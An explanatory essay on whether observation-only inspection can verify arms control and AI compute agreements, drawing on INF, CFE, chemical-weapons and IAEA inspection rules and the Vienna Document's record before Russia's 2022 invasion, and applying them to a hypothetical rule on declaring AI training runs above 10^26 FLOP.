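# Can observation-only inspection verify compliance with arms control or AI compute rules?

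## What verification by observation means

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In observation-only inspection, inspectors may look, count, measure, read agreed records and ask questions, but neither they nor their instruments may operate, stop, seize or direct anything. States have long checked on each other's armies this way, and since about 2023 there has been a small research literature on whether the same approach could work for the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI).

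Suppose two states agree to declare any AI training run above 10^26 FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The threshold is high enough that the rule would apply only to very large projects. Outsiders may watch each state's computing facilities but may not touch them. At best, they could establish that the declared runs took place as described and that nothing they can see looks like an undeclared run. They could not halt anything, and they would need other evidence about the places they cannot see.

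No such agreement exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes a means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November the two presidents reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement includes this understanding, so a monitor has no text to check conduct against. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how governance goals could become concrete, checkable claims. For example, "We declared every run above 10^26 FLOP" is concrete and checkable in a way that "We develop AI responsibly" is not.

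Researchers are fairly hopeful about checkable claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special monitoring hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect that states could eventually do this, but warn that cheats could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done.

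### Four tasks under one name

People use the word "verification" loosely for four activities. Monitoring is gathering facts. Verification in the strict sense is judging from those facts whether a party complies. Enforcement is what others do about a violation, and prevention is anything that keeps a violation from happening.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, treats monitoring as one part of verification. The people who monitor are often not the ones who judge compliance. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) report what they found, and the member states decide whether anyone broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Schaller (2021) explains in *Strengthening the Role of the OSCE in Times of Increased Tensions*. The International Atomic Energy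 Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, makes the judgement itself and reports only its overall conclusions. Governments can disagree with the agency, but most rely on its assessments.

An observer can do either of these jobs without interfering with anything, but enforcement needs someone else. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, noting that after a monitor has detected a violation, states still have to penalise or stop the violator, for instance through sanctions, export controls or dropping their own compliance. Prevention can work without observers. The United States restricts China's access to high-end AI chips and allows some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, under licence. Refusing a licence keeps those chips out of a training run whether or not anyone is watching the data centre.

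Observation can help prevent violations by deterring them. A government that expects to be caught may decide that a violation is not worth committing. Monitoring does not have to be perfect to deter, because a government considering cheating can never be sure of escaping notice, and UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even low levels of verification can have an effect. But observation will not deter a government that expects no consequences or is ready to bear them. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA describes the deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects more deterrence where detection is better.

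Deterrence and enforcement both depend on detecting violations early enough to act on them. The IAEA therefore plans its inspections around estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. For a large training run, which usually takes months, the natural deadline for detection is the end of the run, when the state has the finished model. A monitor who reads the logs once a year could describe a violation accurately but too late to stop it.

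Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would verify compliance very well by blocking AI chips from doing non-compliant work. Because this hardware enforces compliance, it falls outside observation-only inspection. They advise caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Access and authority

Monitors differ in their access and their authority. Access is how much a monitor may see and measure, where and when. Authority is what it may make happen. The two vary separately, so an inspector who may go everywhere does not necessarily have much authority.

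The IAEA has broad access but cannot force entry. In 2018 it carried out 2,195 safeguards inspections, with about 385 designated inspectors from around 80 countries, and once a safeguards agreement is in place it can conduct its checks largely at its own discretion. If a state obstructs the inspectors, Schaller notes, the agency can only report the matter to its Board of Governors and to the United Nations. The UN Security Council is the only UN body that can make binding, enforceable decisions, up to sanctions and military force, but it has no standing inspectorate. It had to create a special commission to find out what weapons Iraq had.

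Observation-only inspection gives inspectors no authority, but it can give them almost any level of access. Treaties usually specify this access in detail, down to the equipment an inspector may carry. Under "managed access", the inspected party may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers before the inspectors enter. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors to X-ray missile canisters to identify the type of missile inside, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal its design.

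The scales separate two worries a state can have about monitors, espionage and interference. A promise that monitors will never interfere does not protect against espionage. Limiting their access or giving them a coarser instrument can, though a coarser instrument does not address interference. Espionage is a major worry with AI because the data that would best prove compliance (the model, the training data and the code) are also what a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure computers to do much of the inspection, taking in detailed records and releasing little more than a verdict.

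### The terms of inspection

Most regimes begin with a declaration, in which a party states what it has, where it keeps it and what it is doing. A declared site is a place that the party lists in the declaration and opens to inspection on agreed terms. Monitors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what is in it is true, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing.

Completeness is much the harder of the two to verify, as the IAEA learned from experience. Its inspectors used to concentrate on nuclear material at declared facilities. Then undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in states that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness, which led in 1997 to a model protocol giving it wider legal powers to obtain information and access. For the two states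 and their 10^26 rule, verification depends almost entirely on completeness, because a run above the threshold is lawful once the state has declared it. A state violates the rule by failing to declare such a run or by understating it.

Inspections differ in how much warning the host gets and in whether they imply suspicion. Routine inspections follow a schedule. Short-notice inspections give the host less time to tidy up but don't imply wrongdoing. A challenge inspection happens when one party demands it because it suspects a violation, so treaties usually put the demand before a committee. Under a "red light" rule the inspection goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it, and under a "green light" rule it waits for a vote in favour. The OPCW uses a red light rule. Its Executive Council can block a request it considers abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority.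 When UNIDIR and VERTIC wrote their handbook, states had seldom used challenge inspections under any treaty and had not abused them.

States also watch each other without an invitation. They use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The term is something of a euphemism, because in practice it covers every source a government has. Several nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. These methods matter most for finding what has not been declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, finds that six include satellite surveillance to detect hidden computing capacity.

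### How often a monitor is right

No inspection method catches every violation, and most sometimes flag lawful cases. A method's detection rate is the share of real violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases it wrongly flags. Judging a method requires both rates, because a monitor who flagged every data centre would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

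In AI, for example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect training from a data centre's electricity use. On simulated data from an operator who did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That sounds close to conclusive, but how much an alarm is worth also depends on how common violations are. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *v* for the share of all cases that really are violations. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

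*dv* / (*dv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

In a hypothetical caseload of 1,000 lawful cases and 5 violations, a monitor with the rates above would flag about 5 real violations and 10 lawful cases, so about two in three alarms would be false. The method would still be useful, because 15 cases are far easier to investigate than 1,005. An alarm is a reason to investigate further, but it would be reckless to treat it as proof of a violation.

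Repeating an inspection raises both the chance of detecting a violation and the chance of a false alarm. In an IAEA example, one inspection of fresh reactor fuel is designed to have a 50% chance of finding gross defects. Two such inspections together have a 75% chance if their results are independent. Similarly, if each test has a 1% false alarm rate, 100 independent tests of an honest operator have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A regime's designers therefore have to decide in advance how many groundless accusations the parties can tolerate, which is both a political and a statistical question.

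### Why AI chips are hard to judge by looking

An AI model is a long list of numbers stored in a file. Training sets these numbers. Chips repeatedly run huge quantities of text or other data through the model, calculate how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot.

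AI chips are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies connect thousands of them into clusters and house these in data centres, buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. Baker and colleagues call computing "large-scale" when it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and they note that by early 2025 the most advanced projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. The operator, who runs the data centre, is often a private company, although it is the state that makes the commitment in an international agreement.

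AI chips are hard to monitor by observation because they are dual-use, meaning the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. A cluster can serve customers one week and train a model the next. It can also do work unrelated to AI; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling. A treaty that caps the number of tanks is easier to verify because it limits the objects themselves, so a monitor who counts too many tanks has found the violation. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task, since the same material can serve a reactor or a bomb, but enrichment changes uranium in ways they can measure, whereas a forbidden run leaves the chip unchanged.

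Switching the chips off would ensure compliance, but it would also stop permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI systems may be producing great economic value or supporting critical services, so verification has to rule out large training runs while letting permitted work continue. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because under a ban the existence of the prohibited item is itself a violation. The 10^26 rule is a limit that allows training, including a great deal of undeclared training, so the monitor has to know how much is taking place.

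Baker and colleagues identify four claims that outsiders would have to establish to rule out a large violation. The first is that the computing a state declared happened as declared. The second is that it had the properties the rules require, such as a required safety test, though the bare 10^26 rule requires only the declaration. The third is that the chips in known data centres did no other large computation. The fourth is that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, where a run could take place unseen.

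A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever of these claims monitors check least reliably, so the whole regime's detection rate is roughly that of its weakest check. If monitors would catch 95% of violations inside known data centres but only 30% of hidden ones, the figure to plan with is 30%. Small violations under several of the four headings could also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check below the agreement's limit, for instance at half of it.

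## Writing the monitor's mandate

A monitor's mandate is the part of an agreement that lists what monitors may do and what the host must do for them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in UNIDIR's *On-Site Inspections* (1999) that such rules set both the limits and the content of an inspection, and that no verification system can be stricter than the legal text behind it. Monitors of the 10^26 rule will therefore be able to rely only on the powers and help that its negotiators write into the mandate.

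### How treaties separate looking from directing

The main inspection regimes have much the same rule. Monitors look and ask, and the host's own staff carry out any work required.

The lightest version is the Vienna Document, a set of transparency measures for armed forces that the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last updated in 2011. States invite one another to observe certain military activities, and each must accept up to three inspections of its military sites a year. The OSCE also lists evaluation visits, in which outsiders check the information that armies exchange about their units. OSCE's *What are military facility visits?* describes visitors who are unarmed, aim to dispel concerns and report back to the participating states. The commitments are political and have no legal force. Observers at an army exercise have very little equipment to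 operate, so a mandate of this kind mostly covers where visitors may go and what they may see.

In the 1987 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy two classes of ground-launched missile and to let each other's inspectors check. Inspectors may not "interfere directly with on-going activities at the inspection site", and they must avoid delaying the facility unnecessarily or affecting its safety. They may bring measuring tapes, scales, radiation detectors and a camera, but only the escort may take pictures. The escort takes those the inspectors request, using an instant camera that makes two prints, one for each side. If the two sides cannot agree what a building is for, the host photographs it on request, and the report includes the question, the host's explanation and the picture.

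The *Protocol on Inspection* to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limits heavy weapons, has almost the same wording on interference, but its rules on cameras are looser. Inspectors can take their own photographs of the tanks and guns, though they need the escort's approval to photograph sensitive points or the inside of most buildings.

The most explicit rules cover working plants, where an outsider at the controls could hurt people. Under the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not operate any facility. If they think they need to see a particular operation, they ask the facility's representative to have it performed, and the representative does so as far as possible. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has the same ban and also bars inspectors from directing a facility's staff to carry out an operation. They can only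 request it. According to India's national authority for the chemical convention, the NACWC, inspectors at a plant have unimpeded access to the site within the terms of their mandate, and they may ask questions, inspect records of the declared activities and request photographs.

In the UNIDIR collection, Rich Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform of safeguards in the 1990s, compares the nuclear inspector to a financial auditor. The plant operator keeps the records, reports every receipt and shipment of nuclear material, and periodically takes a physical inventory. The inspector then checks these statements independently. Like an auditor who thinks a company is badly run, the inspector has no authority to take over a reactor.

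Monitors can remain observers even while weapons are being destroyed. Under the INF treaty, each country crushed, burned or blew up its own missiles by agreed procedures. Inspectors from the other side recorded the type and number of missiles beforehand, watched the work, and signed a statement that it was complete. If they saw a departure from the procedures, they had the right to point it out to the escort, but not to stop the work or take it over.

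### Mandates that give control

The UN Security Council wrote a different kind of mandate for Iraq in Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to a UN Special Commission for destruction, removal or rendering harmless, and to destroy its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres under the commission's supervision. Iraq also had to place any material usable in nuclear weapons under the exclusive control of the IAEA, whose inspectors ordinarily may not direct a facility's staff to operate equipment.

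Resolution 1441, of November 2002, was more detailed about how inspections would work. It gave the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the commission's successor, the right to freeze a site by declaring an exclusion zone around it, where Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement so that nothing in the site was changed or removed. They could also remove or destroy prohibited items at their sole discretion, and impound or close the equipment for making them.

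Inspectors in Iraq observed and measured much as inspectors do elsewhere, but their mandate also let them, rather than the host, decide what happened to the items they inspected. A body with the power to bind Iraq imposed these terms after it lost a war. States that negotiate as equals follow what UNIDIR and VERTIC call a rule of reciprocity, under which a party can expect to intrude on others only as far as it lets them intrude on it. If the United States wanted the right to close a data centre in China, it would have to accept a Chinese right to close one in Texas.

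A mandate can also grant inspectors a power without giving them the means to use it. The inspectors in Iraq had no force of their own, so if Iraq refused them entry to a site, they had to go back to the UN Security Council.

### Borderline powers

Some powers are harder to classify, and it helps to ask who does the work and who decides that it will happen. The monitor is still observing if the host's staff carry out a step that the treaty specified in advance. But if the monitor can make up a step during an inspection and the host must carry it out, the monitor is directing the facility, even without touching anything.

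A seal is a tag or wire that shows whether anyone has opened a container or a door. The IAEA uses seals where the state has agreed to them. The host can break a seal at any time, but will then have to explain why. Because a seal shows access without preventing it, placing one counts as observation. So does putting special marks on a tank before its destruction, which CFE inspectors may do so that they can recognise the remains.

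A seal gives the monitor control if the mandate also forbids the host to open the door without the monitor's consent. The INF treaty has a similar arrangement for the inspectors' own equipment, which is kept between inspections in a secure store at the point of entry under a "dual key" system, so neither side can get at it alone. In a data centre, a dual-key lock on a cabinet of spare chips would stop the operator from getting at them alone, whereas a seal would only give evidence of whether the cabinet had been opened.

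Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host's representatives normally take samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence. Inspectors take samples themselves only if the host has agreed in advance. The plant does not need the few millilitres of liquid it loses, so sampling counts as observation as long as the mandate limits how much monitors may take and what they may test it for. The serious objection to sampling is espionage, because a sample can reveal far more than whether the host has complied. With AI, the best evidence is also the most worth stealing, so a mandate would have to specify how large a sample may be, where it may be examined, and with what tools.

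The CFE protocol requires a state to keep a working register at every site where it destroys or converts weapons, recording each item's serial number and the dates on which work on it began and ended. Inspectors may read the register during their visits. The burden of keeping it comes from the treaty the host signed, and the inspector adds nothing to it. Reading and copying agreed records is therefore observation, while taking the originals, as Resolution 1441 allowed in Iraq, is seizure. The same distinction would apply to a data centre's logs. Monitors could read them and report a gap, but a right to delay the operator's next job until the gap was filled would be control.

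**Asking for a machine to be run.** Negotiators can let inspectors demand some actions and only request others, as the CFE protocol does. A state may convert certain attack helicopters to a support role by removing their weapons equipment, and inspectors may then check the result. If they ask, the escort must remove the panels covering the places where the components and wiring used to be. Inspectors may also ask to see a weapon component switched on, but the host may refuse. The protocol gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that an open panel shows only an empty space, whereas switching on weapons equipment could be dangerous or reveal how it performs.

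Both requests are compatible with observation because the host's people do the work and the treaty specifies the act. The AI equivalent is asking an operator to repeat part of a recorded computation so that monitors can compare the results. The monitors are still observing if the operator's staff run it, up to a limit the agreement sets in advance, but they would be operating the data centre if they could send their own jobs to the chips.

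**Demanding a pause during a count** is the hardest of the five to place. Anyone counting movable objects wants them to stay put, and the INF treaty provides for this. Inspectors give at least 16 hours' notice but name the site only after they have landed. Within an hour after the time set for naming the site, the host must stop any treaty-limited missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving it. Once the inspection has begun, no vehicle big enough to carry such an item may leave until the inspectors have looked at the vehicle.

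On a strict reading, an inspector who keeps a lorry waiting at the gate is doing more than observing. But the restriction is still close to observation, because it follows from the treaty's timetable without an order from the inspectors, covers only movements that could spoil the count, and ends soon. The team must arrive within nine hours of the time for naming the site. Preparations take up to one hour and the inspection up to 24, with eight more if the escort agrees, for a total of at most 42 hours. The exclusion zones in Iraq went beyond observation, because the inspectors declared the zones themselves and all movement inside them had to stop.

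For a count of AI chips, the two states could copy the narrower rule. The operator would keep all chips in the building during the count but could leave them running. A power to halt the computing would be much more expensive for the operator and would add little to the count.

### Why states keep monitors to observation

Sovereignty is the oldest reason for limiting monitors to observation. At its first special session on disarmament, in 1978, the UN General Assembly called for verification methods that do not unduly interfere in other states' internal affairs or jeopardise their economic and social development, as UNIDIR and VERTIC recount. The right to halt a factory would give inspectors power over part of another country's economy. Governments also protect their sovereignty in smaller matters. Under the INF treaty, if the host determines that an inspector has broken the conditions of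 inspection, the other side must strike that person from its list and remove them from the country at once, and the host doesn't have to prove the violation to anyone.

Much of the detail in the texts comes from fear of spying. Escorts examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it can be used only for the inspection, and impound whatever fails. The treaties also limit access by size. INF inspectors may look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it is large enough to hold one of the limited items. Under the CFE protocol, the host may cover sensitive equipment and refuse access to containers that measure less than two metres in any direction. If the host refuses access, it must say whether the limited weapons are inside and, if so, how many and of what type.

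Size limits work well for tanks because inspectors can skip any space too small to hold one, such as a safe or filing cabinet. An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so a size limit would either exclude too many possible hiding places or protect almost nothing from inspection. The two states would need another way to decide what monitors may open, such as whether a space has the power and cooling that a working cluster requires.

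The rule against operating equipment also leaves responsibility for accidents with the people who know the equipment. If an inspector works a valve and the plant leaks, the operator will blame the inspector, and the inspector's government will blame the plant. Similarly, an operator who lost weeks of AI training to a fault would suspect any outsider who had worked on the cluster. The rule also protects the evidence, because a host cannot attribute an odd reading to an inspector's mistake.

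Limiting monitors to observation also makes it easier for them to be impartial. In the UNIDIR collection, ElBaradei argues that technically competent inspectors who are loyal to an impartial international body can create more confidence than states checking each other. That confidence would be harder to keep if the inspectors could also shut a site down, because every finding would then be the first step toward a decision with serious consequences, and both sides would have reason to pressure the inspectors. Reports under the CFE protocol are deliberately plain, giving the place, the times, and the number and type of weapons the team saw. The escort may add its comments and countersigns the report within an hour.

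### What speaks for stronger powers

The main argument against observation-only mandates is that the host controls the pace of the inspection. When CFE inspectors name a declared site, the host may take up to six hours to prepare for them, and it has nine hours to get them there, or fifteen in difficult terrain. It chooses the transport and the route. If the inspectors want to see the site from the air, the host provides the helicopter and flies it. The host can also refuse a challenge inspection. It must answer within two hours, and if it refuses, it must give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no limited weapons, which is worth little coming from the party under suspicion.

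UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that, in relatively rare cases, a violator may use the verification system to support a false claim of compliance. A weak mandate makes this easier by letting the host steer more of the visit, and the other parties may then be worse off than if nobody had visited.

Treaty drafters have mostly dealt with obstruction by setting deadlines and penalties for delay, without changing the monitors' authority. Under the CFE protocol, a host may not refuse an inspection of a declared site, and it may delay one only for reasons outside its control or because too many teams are already present. If it refuses a challenge inspection, the refusal does not count towards the number it must accept, and the inspectors may name another place at once. If it keeps them out of part of an area for more than four hours, they may call off the visit. ElBaradei considers even obstruction useful,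 because a state's reluctance to cooperate is a timely warning to others that something may be wrong.

These answers work well where the other parties are prepared to treat stalling as evidence, but they can't recover what the inspectors missed while they waited. That is a bigger problem for AI than for heavy weapons, because moving a tank battalion takes time and leaves traces, while an operator can change what a cluster is computing in minutes. A visit on six hours' notice would reveal little about what the chips were doing that morning.

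If a host delays inspectors, a record that builds up while the chips work and that the operator cannot alter afterwards would help more than stronger inspection powers. The host would then gain very little from the delay. Stronger powers would not help much, since even an inspector who could freeze the site on arrival would arrive too late. Hardware that blocks forbidden work would remove the wait altogether, but this would be control rather than observation.

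The two states with the 10^26 rule would have to settle at least the following points. The table shows which of the wider choices go beyond observation and amount to control.

| Point to settle | Narrower choice, and what speaks for it | Wider choice, and what speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and instruments | The host uses them on request. This limits spying. | Monitors use approved devices themselves. They depend less on the host's goodwill. |
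| Seals | The host may break a seal but must explain. Work can go on in an emergency. | The host needs consent to open. This prevents removal, but it is control. |
| Samples | The host takes them while monitors watch. Safety and secrets stay with the host. | Monitors take them by prior agreement. They can be surer that the sample is representative. |
| Records | Monitors read agreed records on site. Less information leaks. | Monitors may seize originals. The host cannot alter them later, but this is control. |
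| Running equipment | The host may refuse a request. This avoids accidents and disclosure. | The host must perform acts that the treaty lists. Refusal can no longer block a check. |
| Movement during a count | The host carries on as usual. Inspection costs it little. | The host holds back the counted items for a fixed time. The count is more reliable. A freeze at the monitors' discretion would be control. |
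| Undeclared places | The host may refuse but must give assurances. More states will sign. | The host must admit monitors within a deadline. Suspicions get an answer. |
| Violations | Monitors report them. They stay impartial, and governments decide what to do. | Monitors may close the site or remove equipment. This can end a violation quickly, but it is control and few states would accept it. |

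## Observing announced military exercises

An army preparing for an exercise gathers much of what it would need for an attack, including troops, fuel and vehicles. Since 1987, European states have therefore had to announce their larger exercises and let foreign observers watch the biggest ones. These visits were routine for years, but Russia still invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### From the notice to the final discussion

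The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) sets the current rules and keeps the troop and equipment thresholds of the 1999 edition, whose text appears in OSCE (2005). By 15 November, each state sends the others a calendar of the large exercises it expects to hold the following year. It then sends a formal notice at least 42 days before any exercise that will reach one of the thresholds in the first column below. If the exercise reaches a threshold in the second column, the state must also invite observers.

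| Size of the exercise | Notice required | Observers invited |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Suppose a state plans an exercise with 14,000 troops. Its notice gives the purpose, the level of command, the number of troops and heavy weapons from each country, the coordinates of the area, and the dates and tactical purpose of each phase. Every other participating state may send two observers, who can be officers, civilians or staff from its embassy in the host country. The host collects them from an agreed place and drives them to the area before the programme starts.

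On arrival, the observers get a map, a daily schedule and a briefing on any changes since the notice. They can use their own binoculars, cameras, dictaphones and hand-held night-vision devices once the host has approved the equipment. The host briefs them at least once a day and must show them combat and support units from every participating division. Where possible, they also visit smaller units and talk to commanders and soldiers. A helicopter flight is the easiest way to judge the size of an exercise, and the rules encourage the host to provide one but don't require it. The host can keep observers away from restricted sites.

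The programme must run for as long as the exercise is above the observation threshold. At the end the observers discuss what they saw with each other and with the host's officials. The rules on observation do not require a joint report, so the observers report to their own governments.

Two observers on a guided tour can check that the units listed in the notice are present, that the phases follow the announced order, and that the commanders' accounts match what the troops are doing. They cannot count 14,000 soldiers, but these checks are a reasonable test of whether the announcement is correct. The observers learn almost nothing about troops elsewhere in the country.

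There is also a large exception for snap exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops. The host only has to announce them when they begin, and has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours. A government can therefore put a large force in the field for three days before any foreign observer is entitled to see it.

### Inspections at short notice

Under the Vienna Document, a state that suspects a neighbour of failing to announce an exercise can demand an inspection instead of waiting for an invitation. The requesting state names an area and gives as little as 36 hours' notice, and the host must answer within 24 hours. A team of up to four then has 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both, though the host may close off sensitive points. The inspecting state then sends a report to all the participating states, which gives them a common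 record that an observation visit may not provide.

The main limit is that a state has to accept only three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same country. For Russia, that means at most six days of inspection a year across all its territory west of the Urals. Inspections by friendly governments also count toward the quota, and states have often rushed to make their requests early in the year, so there may be no inspections left for a country that becomes worried late in the year.

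### What the Stockholm Document changed

These rules grew out of much weaker ones. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states gave 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, and inviting observers was optional. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 extended the rules to the Urals. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, states had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. States could also request inspections, which the host could not refuse.

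The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had for the first time accepted automatic inspection of its conventional forces deep inside its territory. The talks spent their first eighteen months on whether to adopt concrete measures at all, and a substantial agreement looked possible only after the Soviet Union dropped its objection to inspection in late summer 1986.

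In August 1987 an American team inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. States carried out 18 inspections in roughly the first two years, and the reports suggest that they generally followed the rules. Some visits were rumoured to follow the letter of the agreement more than its spirit, but no inspection led to a serious crisis.

The inspections made it normal for officers from one alliance to walk around the other's training grounds. In December 1987 the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty, which let American inspectors into its missile bases. The Stockholm agreement and the INF treaty both followed from Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to improve relations with the West, so the change can't be credited to Stockholm alone. Dunay (2017), in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE*, treats arms control as a reflection of the political climate, and the early inspections fit that view.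 He also notes that negotiators chose some of the 1986 measures so that they would not apply to the most frequent Warsaw Pact exercises of the time.

### The Zapad disputes

Later editions lowered the thresholds, but armies shrank faster. By 2017, Dunay writes, few exercises in Europe were large enough to require observers. The Zapad ("West") exercises, which Russia and Belarus usually hold together every four years, caused the most argument.

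For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have made observation compulsory. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. Dunay thinks the two governments probably lowered the declared figure to stay below the threshold, but he also criticizes the West, where even experts called Zapad-2017 the largest exercise since the Cold War without much evidence. Belarus voluntarily invited some observers, but they could see only the activity in Belarus, and the dispute was largely about what was happening in Russia at the same time.

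Both sides could defend their figures because the thresholds apply to a "single activity" under a single operational command. If several exercises run in the same weeks, a government can report them separately, and each may fall below the threshold. In 2021 the Russian defence ministry announced that about 200,000 people were taking part in Zapad, including about 12,800 in Belarus. Dunay had already pointed out the absurdity of a state announcing figures well above the threshold to its own public without notifying other governments.

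Closer observation cannot settle this kind of dispute, which is about what the rule counts as one exercise. The 10^26 rule for AI would have the same problem if the agreement did not define when several linked computations count as one training run.

Many governments knew that the thresholds were too high. A draft resolution described in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) called for lower thresholds for notifying exercises. NATO members later proposed changes too, but Russia declined to negotiate a new edition of the Vienna Document while, in its view, NATO was trying to contain it. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, nonetheless describes the document as one of the few remaining forms of military cooperation in Europe.

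### The winter of 2021–22

The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for unusual, unannounced troop movements. A worried state can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the concern remains, the country that holds the OSCE chair can lead a meeting, and a meeting of all the participating states can follow. Schaller points out that this procedure has no means of verifying the reply, so the chair has only the information that the two sides provide.

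The OSCE also encourages states to host voluntary visits. Ukraine did so in March 2014, but armed men stopped the visitors from entering Crimea, which Russia was then seizing. In April 2021, Ukraine used the formal procedure to ask about a Russian build-up near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting about the build-up, but it later withdrew some of the troops and did not invade at that time.

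The evidence of a new build-up came mostly from outside the OSCE. In early November 2021 the press published commercial satellite pictures of Russian armour gathering near Yelnya, in western Russia. On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported an American intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly in early 2022. The newspaper had obtained an unclassified document with satellite photographs of forces massing in several places. Russia denied that it planned to invade and said it could move troops on its own territory as it liked.

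In January Latvia said that Russia had cited the pandemic in refusing it an inspection under the Vienna Document. Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, to be held in Belarus from 10 to 20 February. They said it was too small to require notification. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, expected about 30,000 Russian combat troops there, more than three times the notification threshold. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the risk-reduction procedure to ask Belarus for details and found its answer unsatisfactory.

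On 11 February, Ukraine sent Russia its own questions about forces near its border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours. Ukraine then called a meeting, which took place on 15 February without Russia. The same day, the Russian defence ministry announced that some units were returning to their bases. American officials disputed this and said Russia had added up to 7,000 troops. Inspectors with free access to the area could probably have settled much of this dispute in a day or two, but the procedure gave nobody the right to send them.

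On 18 February Michael Carpenter, the American ambassador to the OSCE, told the other states that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. The count included security forces and Russian-led fighters in eastern Ukraine. Two days later Belarus said that the Russian troops would stay past the scheduled end of the exercise. Russia invaded on 24 February, and some of its forces attacked from Belarus.

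The Vienna Document's ordinary rules cover concentrations of troops as well as exercises, so a declared concentration of 169,000 troops would have required notice and observers. The regime failed because the state being asked would not answer, not because the thresholds were too high for a force of that size. Dunay had warned of this weakness in 2017, arguing that a system that assumes governments are honest about where their troops are and what they are doing cannot manage a government that denies the facts.

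### Who still takes part

Since invading Ukraine, Russia has largely stopped exchanging military data and receiving inspectors. Ukraine cannot host normal inspections while it is at war. Many of the remaining states still exchange information and visit one another, but most of them have little reason to fear an attack from each other.

Belarus still invites foreign observers when it chooses to. At Zapad-2025 in September, it said that representatives of 23 countries were watching, including officers from the United States, Turkey and Hungary. The Belarusian part of the exercise involved about 7,000 troops, below the level at which the Vienna Document requires a state to announce an exercise. Vladimir Putin said that the whole exercise involved 100,000. Belarus was therefore hosting selected guests as a courtesy, and they had no right under the observation rules to see the rest of the exercise.

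As of 2026, the states that still follow the rules are using thresholds negotiated in the 1990s.

### Have observers ever given a warning?

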